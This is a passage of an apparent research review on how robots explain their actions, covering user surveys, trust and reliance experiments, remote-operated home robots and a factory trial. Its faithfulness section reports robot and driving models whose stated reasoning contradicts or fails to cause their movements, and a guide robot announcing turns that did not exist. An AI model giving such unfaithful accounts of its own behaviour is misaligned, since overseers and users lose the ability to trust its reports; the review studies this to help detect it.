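The published interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis apparently treated 120 answers from 33 people as independent, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. All the scenarios were also meant to be surprising, so the survey provides little evidence about routine actions. Wachowiak's videos of successful robots provide some of that evidence.

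People seem to want different things after a surprise than after a failure. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) studied explanations from a software agent and found that when the agent did something unexpected that was not a failure, people wanted to understand how it was "thinking". After a failure, they were more interested in repairing or reprogramming it. A worker may therefore be satisfied with the reason for a robot's odd route, but if the robot drops a drill, the worker also needs to know what to do about it.

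### Questions other than "why"

People may want information from a robot even when nothing has gone wrong. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people. They prompted the questions with 15 videos from public demonstrations and seven written reports. Some robots in the videos ran on current learned models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, and others had a human operator. The reports described what a robot had done while its owner was out, including a few failures such as a broken plate.

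The most common questions were about details of the task (21.4%), what the robot could do (12.6%) and how well it had performed (10.7%). The questions people rated most important were about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories.

This seems to contradict the 2024 survey, in which respondents favored why-explanations, but the two surveys are compatible if people want a reason when something surprises them and care more about future mistakes when deciding whether to leave a robot alone in the kitchen. The 2024 respondents chose a response to a particular event, usually a failure or oddity, while the later respondents mostly watched polished demonstrations and made up their own questions. Each later respondent also rated only the questions they had written, so a category's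 average partly reflects who thought of asking such questions.

People new to robots devoted more of their questions to simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while experienced users asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions.

### The preferred content

Wang and colleagues also had their participants rate six explanations of each surprising action. The examples below are invented to show the differences.

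| Content of the explanation | Example for the dishwasher | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | "I want to tidy the kitchen." | 1.59 |
| The circumstances that mattered | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it first." | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary step | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it first, and then I will drive to the table." | 4.06 |
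| Many of the robot's beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cups are on the table, and I cannot open the door while holding things." | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's intentions | "I intend to open the dishwasher, drive to the table, pick up the cups and load them." | 3.34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer a concise statement of the intention behind a confusing action and the circumstances that led to it. Extra details lowered ratings, but much less than leaving out the circumstances did.

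A larger survey found similar results for combining the two elements but more favourable results for goals. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 household actions. One explanation for "The robot prepared a meal" was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Each respondent rated seven explanations of each type from 1 to 7, so the total for a type could range from 7 to 49.

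| Type of explanation | Median total (7 to 49) |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief together | 42 |
| Belief about the situation | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| The action restated | 20 |

Ratings did not differ significantly between explanations that gave only goals and those that gave only beliefs, and 64% of people rated the combination highest or joint highest. Goals probably did so much worse in the kitchen survey because the user had just given the robot its goal. Repeating it added no information, but a robot that starts cooking unprompted needs to say what it is trying to achieve.

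The type of explanation matters too. In *Influence of different explanation types* (2024), people gave high ratings to robots that explained their navigation by citing constraints, but did not respond well to apologetic explanations. Earlier experiments suggested that an apology can help repair trust after an error, but it does not explain why the robot took a longer route.

In an experiment by Ngo (2024), participants who watched a robot fail to pick up and place blocks also preferred spoken explanations to head movements, arm movements and projected images. This is consistent with the confusion over Baxter's headshake. A noisy workshop might need text on a screen instead of speech.

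### Two algorithms for explaining a surprising action

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms for belief-desire-intention robots, which do not need a language model. These robots store beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans. Each plan has a list of steps and the conditions under which it applies. A plan the robot has adopted is called an intention, and it can be part of a larger intention. In the dishwasher example, "open the dishwasher if needed" is part of "store the used cup".

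One algorithm decides when to explain. For every action *a*, it keeps a set *N*(*a*) of the actions that the person expects next. The robot explains its next action, *b*, if

*b* is not in *N*(*a*)

Suppose the robot has just acknowledged the order about the cups, and the person expects it to go to the table, so the set contains only "go to the table". The robot's next action is "go to the dishwasher", so the algorithm marks it for explanation. The algorithm also adds it to the set so that the robot will not explain the same sequence again.

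If all the sets start empty, the robot explains every sequence once. A designer can avoid this by entering common pairs in advance, such as opening a door and then going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, because someone who walks into the kitchen has not heard the order and may be surprised by actions that the person who gave it expects.

The other algorithm builds the explanation in three steps:

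1. It collects the conditions attached to the current intention and to the larger intentions that contain it. Here the important condition is that the dishwasher door is closed.
2. It goes through the coming actions until it finds one that changes any of these conditions. Going to the dishwasher leaves the door closed, but the next action, opening the door, changes the condition.
3. It returns the conditions and the actions up to that point.

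The result is "door closed; go to the dishwasher; open the door", or, in ordinary words, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it." The algorithm leaves out the later trip to the table, the kind of unnecessary detail that lowered the ratings.

A person might still wonder why the robot did not collect the cups on its way. It may be unable to open the door while holding them, but the algorithm includes this fact only if a programmer has listed it among the plan's conditions. If no upcoming action changes a condition, the algorithm returns the whole remaining plan, which could be long. The sets of expected actions also ignore circumstances. After one explanation, the robot treats going to the dishwasher first as expected, even when the door is already open and the detour is pointless.

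Wang and colleagues ran the algorithms in a simulated household but did not test the resulting explanations on people. The method for detecting surprises could probably work with a language model that plans in named actions, such as RoboGPT's grab, move and drop. Building the explanation is harder, because a language model does not store the conditions that led to its plan. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without records of what the robot did, such a model may make up answers to people's questions. A vision-language-action model would be even harder to explain this way, because it produces neither named actions nor conditions.

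### Human-like robots and sources of trust

A robot's appearance slightly changes the explanations people expect from it. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot looks like a machine, NAO is moderately human-like, and Nadine closely resembles a woman. Each person read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each one, giving 1,800 explanations.

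The share of explanations implying that the robot could think, want or perceive something ranged from 64% for the Toyota robot to 74% for Nadine. The number of such explanations rose with the robot's human-likeness, but the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.18, p = 0.018), and the researchers did not correct for the many correlations they tested. People were more likely to mention scanning or sensors when they saw the Toyota robot, and less likely to mention an order from the user when the robot looked more human.

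Kopecka and Such point out that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they prefer or find most useful. "I saw that you were tired" may sound natural from a human-like robot but exaggerate what its camera and software can detect. They suggest that less human-like wording might correct such impressions, though they did not test this.

Human-likeness was only a control variable in a survey of trust in cooking robots, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. Nandi (2026), in *What Makes People Trust Robots?*, reports that the researchers surveyed 201 people in China, whom they recruited through online communities. They examined four factors:

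- empathy, which concerns the emotional side of trust
- competence, or confidence in the robot's abilities
- reciprocity, the social side of working together
- assurance, or trust based on institutions

The survey linked these factors to trust. The researchers also predicted that people who trusted the robot more would see less risk in it and be more willing to adopt it. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships between questionnaire scores at once.

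Such a model cannot establish by itself which factor causes which. Competence may lead people to trust a cooking robot, but people who already trust their robot may also judge it more competent. The factors fit the earlier experiments, in which both useful help and a warm manner could raise trust. But the model has no separate variable for explanations, so it cannot show whether people trust a robot more when it gives better reasons.

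### What an explanation should contain

Together, the surveys provide much stronger evidence for some parts of an explanation than for others. Suppose a worker asks a robot for a drill, and it heads away from the tool rack towards the charging shelf.

| Element | Example | Support in the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | "I am getting the drill from the charging shelf..." | Good, when combined with a reason |
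| Reason | "...because the one on the rack has a flat battery." | Good: the highest-rated explanations include it |
| Alternative | "I could bring the corded drill instead." | Indirect |
| Confidence | "I have not checked that the other battery is full." | Indirect |
| What the person can do | "Say 'corded' if you can't wait." | Some, mainly after failures |

The argument for mentioning an alternative is based on how people ask questions. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, cites several studies in which people's questions about plans were contrastive, meaning they asked why the robot did one thing instead of another. Yet only two of the 1,800 explanations in Kopecka and Such's survey mentioned an alternative. People may leave it out because the question already implies it.

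A robot can also answer a contrastive question without naming the alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) gives the example of a robot that mixes pancake batter by hand. The full explanation is that it wanted to make the mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation is "I did this because I do not have a mixer", which is enough for somebody who expected it to use one.

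People considered questions about correct behaviour important, which suggests that they would want to know how sure the robot is, but none of these surveys compared explanations with and without a statement of confidence. As with help requests, the robot should base that statement on measurements, not on the language model's own confidence.

Advice about what the person can do has more direct support, because some people wanted to fix Baxter or correct their own request. It is also the element most relevant to control, because the worker can use it to change what happens next.

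Explanations that always included all five elements would be longer than people prefer. A sensible default is for the robot to give its intention and the reason when an action is likely to surprise someone. It can add its uncertainty when that should change what the worker does, offer advice when the worker needs to act, and describe the alternatives if the worker asks a follow-up question. No survey has tested this combination.

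### Why a preferred explanation may not help

Most of these surveys asked people what they wanted or found useful, but didn't have them make a decision that could be right or wrong. Kopecka, Such and Luck, for example, asked how useful an explanation was for understanding the robot's action. An explanation can make people feel that they understand a robot without helping them predict its next mistake.

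In the survey of 468 people, those with a more positive attitude toward the robot rated all four types of explanation as more useful, including the one that only restated the action. Like the players in the firefighting game, respondents could not check whether an explanation was true.

Suppose a robot brings the wrong drill bit for 20 of every 100 requests. As in the example of Ana and Ben, a check takes 5 seconds and an uncaught mistake wastes 60. If the robot always says, "I chose this bit because it fits the plan", the worker cannot tell the right bits from the wrong ones. Checking all of them takes 100 × 5 = 500 seconds, compared with the 20 × 60 = 1,200 seconds wasted if the worker checks none.

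Suppose the robot says, "The label is worn, so I guessed from the size" on 25 occasions, and 16 of those guesses are wrong. If the worker checks only these 25 bits, at 5 seconds each, and misses the other four mistakes, which take 60 seconds each, the total is 25 × 5 + 4 × 60 = 365 seconds. People who rated the two sentences in a questionnaire might well prefer the confident reason, even though the admission of guesswork would save them time.

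## Experiments on what explanations do to trust and judgment

An explanation can change how much a person trusts a robot, whether they notice that a suggestion is wrong, and whether they act on it. These outcomes can change separately. A fluent explanation may raise a worker's trust without helping them spot a wrong drill bit. Another worker may suspect that the bit is wrong but use it anyway because the robot sounded sure. Reliance is appropriate when people follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones, so researchers can measure it only if they know which suggestions were right. Mazzola and colleagues use the term "justified trust" for confidence in a robot that meets people's expectations and communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour.

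Few experiments measure all three outcomes, and the ones that come closest involve written plans or chatbots, not moving robots.

### Correct plans and explained plans

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a classical planner, which searches systematically for a valid sequence of actions. Thirty people recruited online read plans for an imaginary robot that had to carry balls between rooms with two grippers. The classical planner's plans were always correct, while the researchers ensured that half of the language model's plans were correct.

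Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners, in random order: the classical planner, the language model alone, the language model with an explanation, and the language model rewriting its plan from a step the participant picked. Participants accepted or rejected each plan and earned a bonus for correct decisions. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 when they first saw each plan, and again after learning whether it was right or seeing the rewritten version.

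| Planner | Correct decisions (out of 2) | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| Language model alone | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | Not significantly different from the model alone | Not significantly different from the model alone |
| Language model with rewriting | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

Correctness had by far the largest effect on trust. People trusted the classical planner more than the language model both before and after they learned the result (p < 0.001). Explanations increased the number of correct decisions (p = 0.020) but had little effect on trust. Rewriting seemed to increase trust slightly and make decisions slightly worse, but neither difference was significant.

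The improvement in decisions mostly shows that people use a correct verdict when they have one. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each began with a correct verdict on the plan, for example that it was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. Participants read the explanation before they accepted or rejected the plan, whereas with unexplained plans they learned the verdict only after deciding. Even with the explanations, they decided wrongly 12% of the time. If a language model could reliably give such verdicts on its own plans, a person would not need to check them.

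A higher decision score with the classical planner does not necessarily reflect better judgment, because someone who accepted every plan without reading it would score 2 out of 2 with that planner and an average of 1 out of 2 with the language model alone.

The lack of an effect on trust could be a good result, because even a clear explanation of its failures does not make a planner that is wrong half the time more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people calibrate their trust by revealing the planner's limits. However, participants saw only two plans per planner, so they had little chance to learn how reliable each planner was.

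### A guide robot that describes its movements

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), twelve participants held a harness on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, as it led them along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two of them were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Conventional navigation software chose the route. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the comments the robot spoke along the way, with instructions to use no more than eight words.

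Each participant walked two routes with each of three versions of the commentary. After every walk, they rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations from 1 to 5.

| Version | Information given to the language model | Interval between comments | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | Objects in one camera frame | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | Objects in one camera frame, planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
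| Frequent | Objects in four camera frames, planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in overall scores was that people were more satisfied with "obstacles and route" than with "frequent" (p = 0.038). They also trusted "obstacles and route" more, 3.81 against 3.49, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). The frequent version also used more camera frames, so frequency alone may not explain its lower ratings.

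Sighted participants found the frequent comments excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. They also liked hearing about an obstacle twice, once from a distance and once nearby. The averages come mostly from sighted people in eye masks, and the robot's intended users may well prefer more commentary.

Trust and satisfaction were very closely correlated (r = 0.949). Young and colleagues take this to suggest that better explanations are critical for increasing trust, but the correlation could arise even if explanations had no effect on trust at all. Suppose each rating combines a person's general impression of the robot, *g*, with some unrelated variation, *e*:

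satisfaction = *g* + *e*₁ and trust = *g* + *e*₂

If the two unrelated parts vary equally, the correlation between the ratings is

r = variance of *g* / (variance of *g* + variance of *e*)

With a standard deviation of 0.8 for *g* and 0.2 for each *e* (invented figures), r is 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94. A smooth walk could improve a person's general impression, and a collision could worsen it. Some participants had minor collisions with walls or support beams that the robot's object detector did not recognise. People also differ in how generously they fill in questionnaires, and the trust questionnaire included questions about the robot's communication. As in the survey about cooking robots, trust could also influence satisfaction.

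Comparing the three versions gives better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled what the robot said. Trust differed by about a third of a point across the versions, which could be chance. The experiment also had no silent version, so it cannot show whether any commentary raised trust above what good walking alone would have produced.

The language model sometimes announced a turn that did not exist. One participant noticed that the robot's words did not match its movement and was less satisfied with the comments as a result. The researchers could have measured judgment as well as trust if they had recorded how often participants noticed such errors, or how well they anticipated real turns.

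### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) asked 176 online participants to choose between a robot's information and a person's memory. The participants watched a video of Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, acting as a family's health assistant. Following a script, the robot told its user that it was 4 pm and time for their medication, but the user remembered the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined themselves as the user and said what they would do.

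In the high-transparency videos, the robot answered the user's doubts by citing details from its records about an iPad and the family's shared account. In the low-transparency videos, it repeated its information without explanation. The researchers also varied the robot's sociability, but this had no significant effect on people's choices.

Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) followed the robot, including 61 of the 83 in the low-transparency condition and 52 of the 83 in the high-transparency condition. This difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a standard calculation, the explanation could have reduced agreement with the robot by as much as 25 percentage points or increased it by about 3.

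The explanation clearly changed whom people blamed. Half of the participants in the low-transparency groups thought that the user had made a mistake, compared with 22% in the high-transparency groups. The share who suspected that somebody else had changed the robot's information rose from 5% to 35%. These beliefs were closely related to what people chose to do:

| Most likely reason, according to the participant | Followed the robot |
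|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| The clock or time zone changed | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| The robot was at fault | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the information | 12 of 35 (34%) |

Wang and colleagues call the general preference for the robot overtrust, which seems too strong because the video did not establish which time was correct, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The 16 people who blamed the robot but followed it anyway are better evidence of overtrust. They had apparently detected a possible fault and still relied on the robot, so researchers need to measure detection and reliance separately.

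The choice was also artificial, because at home a person could look at the label on the medicine or phone a pharmacist. An explanation that prompted them to do so would be useful even if it did not change their trust in the robot.

### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

The best evidence on appropriate reliance comes from a study of a text chatbot, not a robot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each received eight difficult two-choice questions. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were right, and participants saw them with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The researchers had prepared the answers using ChatGPT and another AI service, Perplexity.

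The last two columns of the table are calculations from the published results. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, and people follow a proportion *a* of its right answers and *b* of its wrong ones, their own answers are right with probability

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | People's accuracy if the chatbot is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if it is right 95% of the time |
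|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 75% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. When it gave sources, people agreed more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones.

Explanations still improved overall accuracy slightly, because they increased agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones. But this calculation treats following a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. With a chatbot that is right half the time, explanations do more harm than good if following a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For a robot whose wrong suggestion could injure somebody, the ratio of harms would be far higher. The final column also assumes that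 people would behave the same way with a much more reliable chatbot, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

An explanation can also discourage people from asking more questions. When answers came without sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about roughly 70% of the unexplained answers but only 28% of the explained ones. The decrease was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. A worker who has heard a satisfying reason from a robot may similarly stop asking it questions, even when another question would reveal an error.

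Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that work out at about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Because only three questions had inconsistent explanations, some of this difference may come from the questions.

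The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. A robot could offer evidence that takes less effort to check, such as a photograph of the label it read or the relevant line of a work order. It is unknown whether that would help workers as much as links helped Kim's participants. The researchers also chose questions that most people answer wrongly, whereas an experienced worker can often judge a tool at a glance.

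### Robots that sound sure

The two blind or visually impaired participants in the guide-robot experiment liked the robot's definite tone, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". But a language model can state a guess as firmly as a fact, and some of this robot's announcements of turns were false.

Stated confidence helps people only if the robot is right more often when it sounds sure than when it sounds doubtful. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) checked this in three text models with thousands of exam questions in five languages. They prompted the models to include phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in their answers. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, and two versions of Llama 3.1 were wrong in 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the Llama models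 were about equally accurate whatever their wording. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

Skipping the check on the tool saved Ana and Ben time only if the tool-fetching robot's confident statements were right more than about 92% of the time. If those statements were right 85% of the time, they should still check the tool.

In a second experiment, Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the beginnings of answers to hard geography questions and had them choose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. Participants often relied on strongly worded answers in every language, but were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. A phrase that makes an English-speaking worker cautious may therefore not have the same effect on a Japanese-speaking colleague.

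People relied even more on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, than on strongly worded ones. A robot that says only "Here is the 6 mm bit" may therefore sound certain. If it often misreads worn labels, giving a figure, such as "I get these wrong about one time in three", would probably be clearer than saying "I think".

### Did the stated reason cause the movement?

A robot can state true facts, sound suitably cautious and still give a false account of its own behaviour. It might take a detour because its software always follows the wall, then explain that a chair was in the way. If there is a chair, the explanation is plausible but not faithful, because the robot would have taken the same route without it. A worker would wrongly expect the robot to go straight once somebody moved the chair.

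Language models make this problem more likely because they can produce a reason for almost any action. Kim and colleagues distinguish an explanation of why an answer is correct from an explanation of how the model arrived at it. Of the 16 ChatGPT users they interviewed, nine thought at least some of its answers explained how it had arrived at them. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

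*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for robots and self-driving cars between functional reasoning, which improves performance, and faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Suppose a car changes lanes and its stated reason is a fallen tree. If the explanation is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when researchers edit the tree out of the camera image. A faithful explanation must match the car's movement, but a match doesn't prove the explanation is faithful, because the model could derive both separately from the same image.

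In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning before each short burst of arm movement. In simulation, they measured whether the gripper opened when the reasoning mentioned a release and closed when it mentioned a grasp. The gripper moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the other 76.1%.

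The cases in which the gripper did not move are weak evidence of unfaithfulness, since an arm that is going to grasp a bowl may still be on its way there. The contradictions are stronger evidence. When the model stated that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

Karnik and colleagues then replaced or removed the model's reasoning and ran the same 100 tasks each time. The arm succeeded in 86% of tasks with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences were not significant. Changing the text changed the gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text described. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which the same model did respond to changed object names, so its reasoning may have some influence on what the arm reaches for.

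A driving model called Alpamayo 1.5 responded better. In one scene, it planned to continue through a junction because of a green light that applied to a different lane. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with reasoning that identified the correct yellow arrow, the car slowed down. Correcting the model's reasoning as it drove cut the collision rate in difficult simulated scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%.

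But a model can act on corrected reasoning and still describe its movements badly. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared Alpamayo 1.5 with another driving model, AutoVLA. They checked whether a stated move to the left or right matched the side where the planned path ended. They also changed the decision in the reasoning and measured how far the path shifted, after subtracting the effect of merely rephrasing it. They compared this shift with the one caused by blanking the cameras.

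| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated side matched the path | 66 of 74 scenes (89%) | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) |
| Shift after changing the decision in the text | 1% to 10% of the camera effect | 14% to 19% of the camera effect |
| Shift after deleting the text | 26% of the camera effect | Less than 1% of the camera effect |

On another set of scenes, the side named in AutoVLA's reasoning matched its path in 187 of 202 cases. The reasoning described its movements well but had little influence on them. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as well as camera images, and that instruction could produce both the stated side and the path. Alpamayo's reasoning had more influence but did not predict which side the car would end up on. Part of this mismatch may come from how the side was measured, because a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right can still end up to the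 right of where it started.

The AutoVLA results also show a weakness in the simpler test used in *Fast ECoT* (2025), which measures faithfulness by cutting a model's reasoning short and calculating how much the action changes. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning text had a considerable effect, but changing what the text meant had much less. The simpler test might therefore wrongly suggest that AutoVLA depends on what its reasoning says. A good test has to replace the stated reason with a different one, as well as remove it.

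Researchers are trying to tie a robot's movements more closely to its stated reasons. *ARC* (2026) warns that a robot model can learn to write suitable reasons while still choosing actions from the camera image. It proposes training on reasoning that links each action to its cause and intended effect. This training made the part of the model that controls movement attend more to the text, but attention alone does not prove that the text determines the action.

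*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a robot's movement against its written plan before the robot makes it. In the paper's example, a model correctly planned to pick up a tin of soup but grasped the cream cheese. The system generates several possible movements and simulates the outcome of each, then a separate vision-language model selects the one that best fits the plan. The plan therefore influences the movement even if the original model would have ignored it. The method improved performance by up to 15% on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, but it needs good predictions of what each movement will do.

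### A persuasive explanation and a checkable one

Suppose a worker asks for the drill bit listed in the work order, and the robot brings one from slot 4 of the rack. It could give either of these explanations:

- **Persuasive:** "I compared the options carefully and chose the best bit for your job."
- **Checkable:** "The work order lists a 6 mm bit, and the label on slot 4 reads 6 mm."

The checkable explanation names two facts that the worker can confirm, while the persuasive one gives the worker nothing to compare with the bit. If a colleague has put an 8 mm bit in slot 4 by mistake, the worker can read the size stamped on the metal and see that it does not match the explanation. In that case the robot's reason is honest but its suggestion is wrong, and the explanation makes the error easier to find.

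Checking these facts does not show that they caused the robot's choice. The robot may have learned to take whatever is in slot 4, because that slot held the right bit throughout its training. An engineer can find out by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the stated reason is faithful | If the robot always takes slot 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the bits and labels of slots 4 and 5 | Goes to slot 5 | Goes to slot 4 |
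| Change the work order to 8 mm | Goes to the slot labelled 8 mm | Goes to slot 4 |
| Put red tape beside slot 4 | Still goes to slot 4 | Still goes to slot 4 |

The first two changes distinguish between the explanations. The tape serves as a control because the robot did not mention it, so it should not affect the robot's choice. If it did, the explanation would have left out something that influenced the choice. The engineer would need to repeat each test several times, since a robot's choice may vary by chance. The results would apply only to situations similar to those tested.

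For a simple choice like this, designers can avoid most of the problem by having an ordinary program read the size from the work order, find the matching label and record both. The language model then only has to put that record into words. The guide robot worked in a similar way, with navigation software choosing the route and a language model describing it, but it still announced turns that did not exist. A fixed sentence with blanks for the size and the slot would be safer, though the wording would be less varied.

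## Robots in use and the laws on oversight and explanation

Buyers and factory workers usually cannot test whether a robot's stated reason caused its movement, as an engineer with a laboratory can, so they depend on what manufacturers disclose and what the law requires. Manufacturers have disclosed little about how often people step in to help the robots now on sale or on trial. European Union law will soon require some machines to tell people what they are about to do and why, though this duty is narrower than it first appears.

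### A home robot with remote operators

NEO is a humanoid household robot made by 1X, a Norwegian-American company. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025, and the robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In July 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO should reach American homes late in the year. 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default. If NEO does not know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely.

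Control of NEO passes to a stranger in another location, whereas in the user studies described earlier it passed between the robot and the person working with it. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the owner first chooses when remote sessions may take place and lists the chores to be done. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that operators work from the company's headquarters in California, see through the robot's cameras and hear the sound it picks up.

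1X says that the owner must consent each time an operator connects, and that lights on the robot's ears show when an operator is connected. According to The Jerusalem Post, owners can also have people blurred in the operator's view and put parts of the home off limits. These controls mainly protect privacy. The owner approves a time period and a list of chores, not individual movements, so an owner who agrees to an hour of laundry does not know how the operator will do it.

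Accounts differ widely on how much of NEO's work remote operators do. In the Jerusalem Post article, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admits that operators will do most of the work at first. BGR reports that NEO can manage only very basic tasks alone, such as opening a door, and that anything longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for it. The closest thing to independent evidence is an October 2025 test by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which every task required a remote operator, according to DroneXL (2025). A Russian magazine article, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described NEO as run by an operator in a headset.

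1X does not appear to have published figures on how often operators step in, and any such figure would depend on whether it counted tasks or time. Suppose that in one day NEO opens 20 doors by itself, taking 30 seconds each time, and an operator steers it through two chores of 45 minutes each. NEO has then done 91% of the tasks alone, but an operator has controlled it for 90% of the working time. Both "autonomous by default" and "mostly operated by people" could describe that day.

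Owners would need a more detailed record to calibrate their trust. Unlike participants in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, NEO's owners know about the operators, but they can't judge the robot's own ability from a neatly folded shirt unless they know whether the robot or an operator folded it. A log of who controlled each chore and how it turned out would let owners see which chores the robot can do unsupervised.

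1X also has reason to want remote sessions for the data they provide. Børnich says that the company needs data from customers' homes to make the robot more independent, and that it will ask people who pre-order to let operators look inside their homes. A fair rule for when to call an operator would have to include both this benefit to the company and the owner's loss of privacy, which the earlier rule for help requests leaves out.

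Promotional videos make it even harder to judge what such robots can do. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the website Token Runner, checked one video from each of ten entries in the site's list of manufacturers' clips, to see whether the video or the manufacturer's page stated that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, had such a statement, one was partly labelled, and five had no statement. The site could not check the 1X video because it had no captions. A label is only a company's claim, but viewers of an unlabelled video may credit the robot with a human operator's skill and overtrust it before they have used it.

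### A factory trial

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind on 10 November 2026. The company had already tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots, made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), a Slovenian news report, describes the same plants, robot and task.

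The model Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall workflow, and a second model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. The company reported a 96% success rate. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran.

More attempts give a more precise estimate of the robots' success rate. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 480 successes in 500 attempts, the range would be about 94% to 98%.

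The results reported by 凤凰网 include no figure for human intervention either. The company calls the sorting autonomous, but someone may still have refilled a bin, straightened a bracket or restarted a robot between attempts. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, the robots completed 86 unaided, a person rescued 10 and 4 failed. The success rate would be 96% if the rescues counted as successes and 86% if they did not. The number of rescues may be more useful than the success rate to a factory manager deciding how many people must stay near the robots.

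Sorting brackets also requires no conversation with a worker. The trial is therefore evidence that a vision-language-action model can do useful factory work, but not that people trust it appropriately or can tell when to overrule it.

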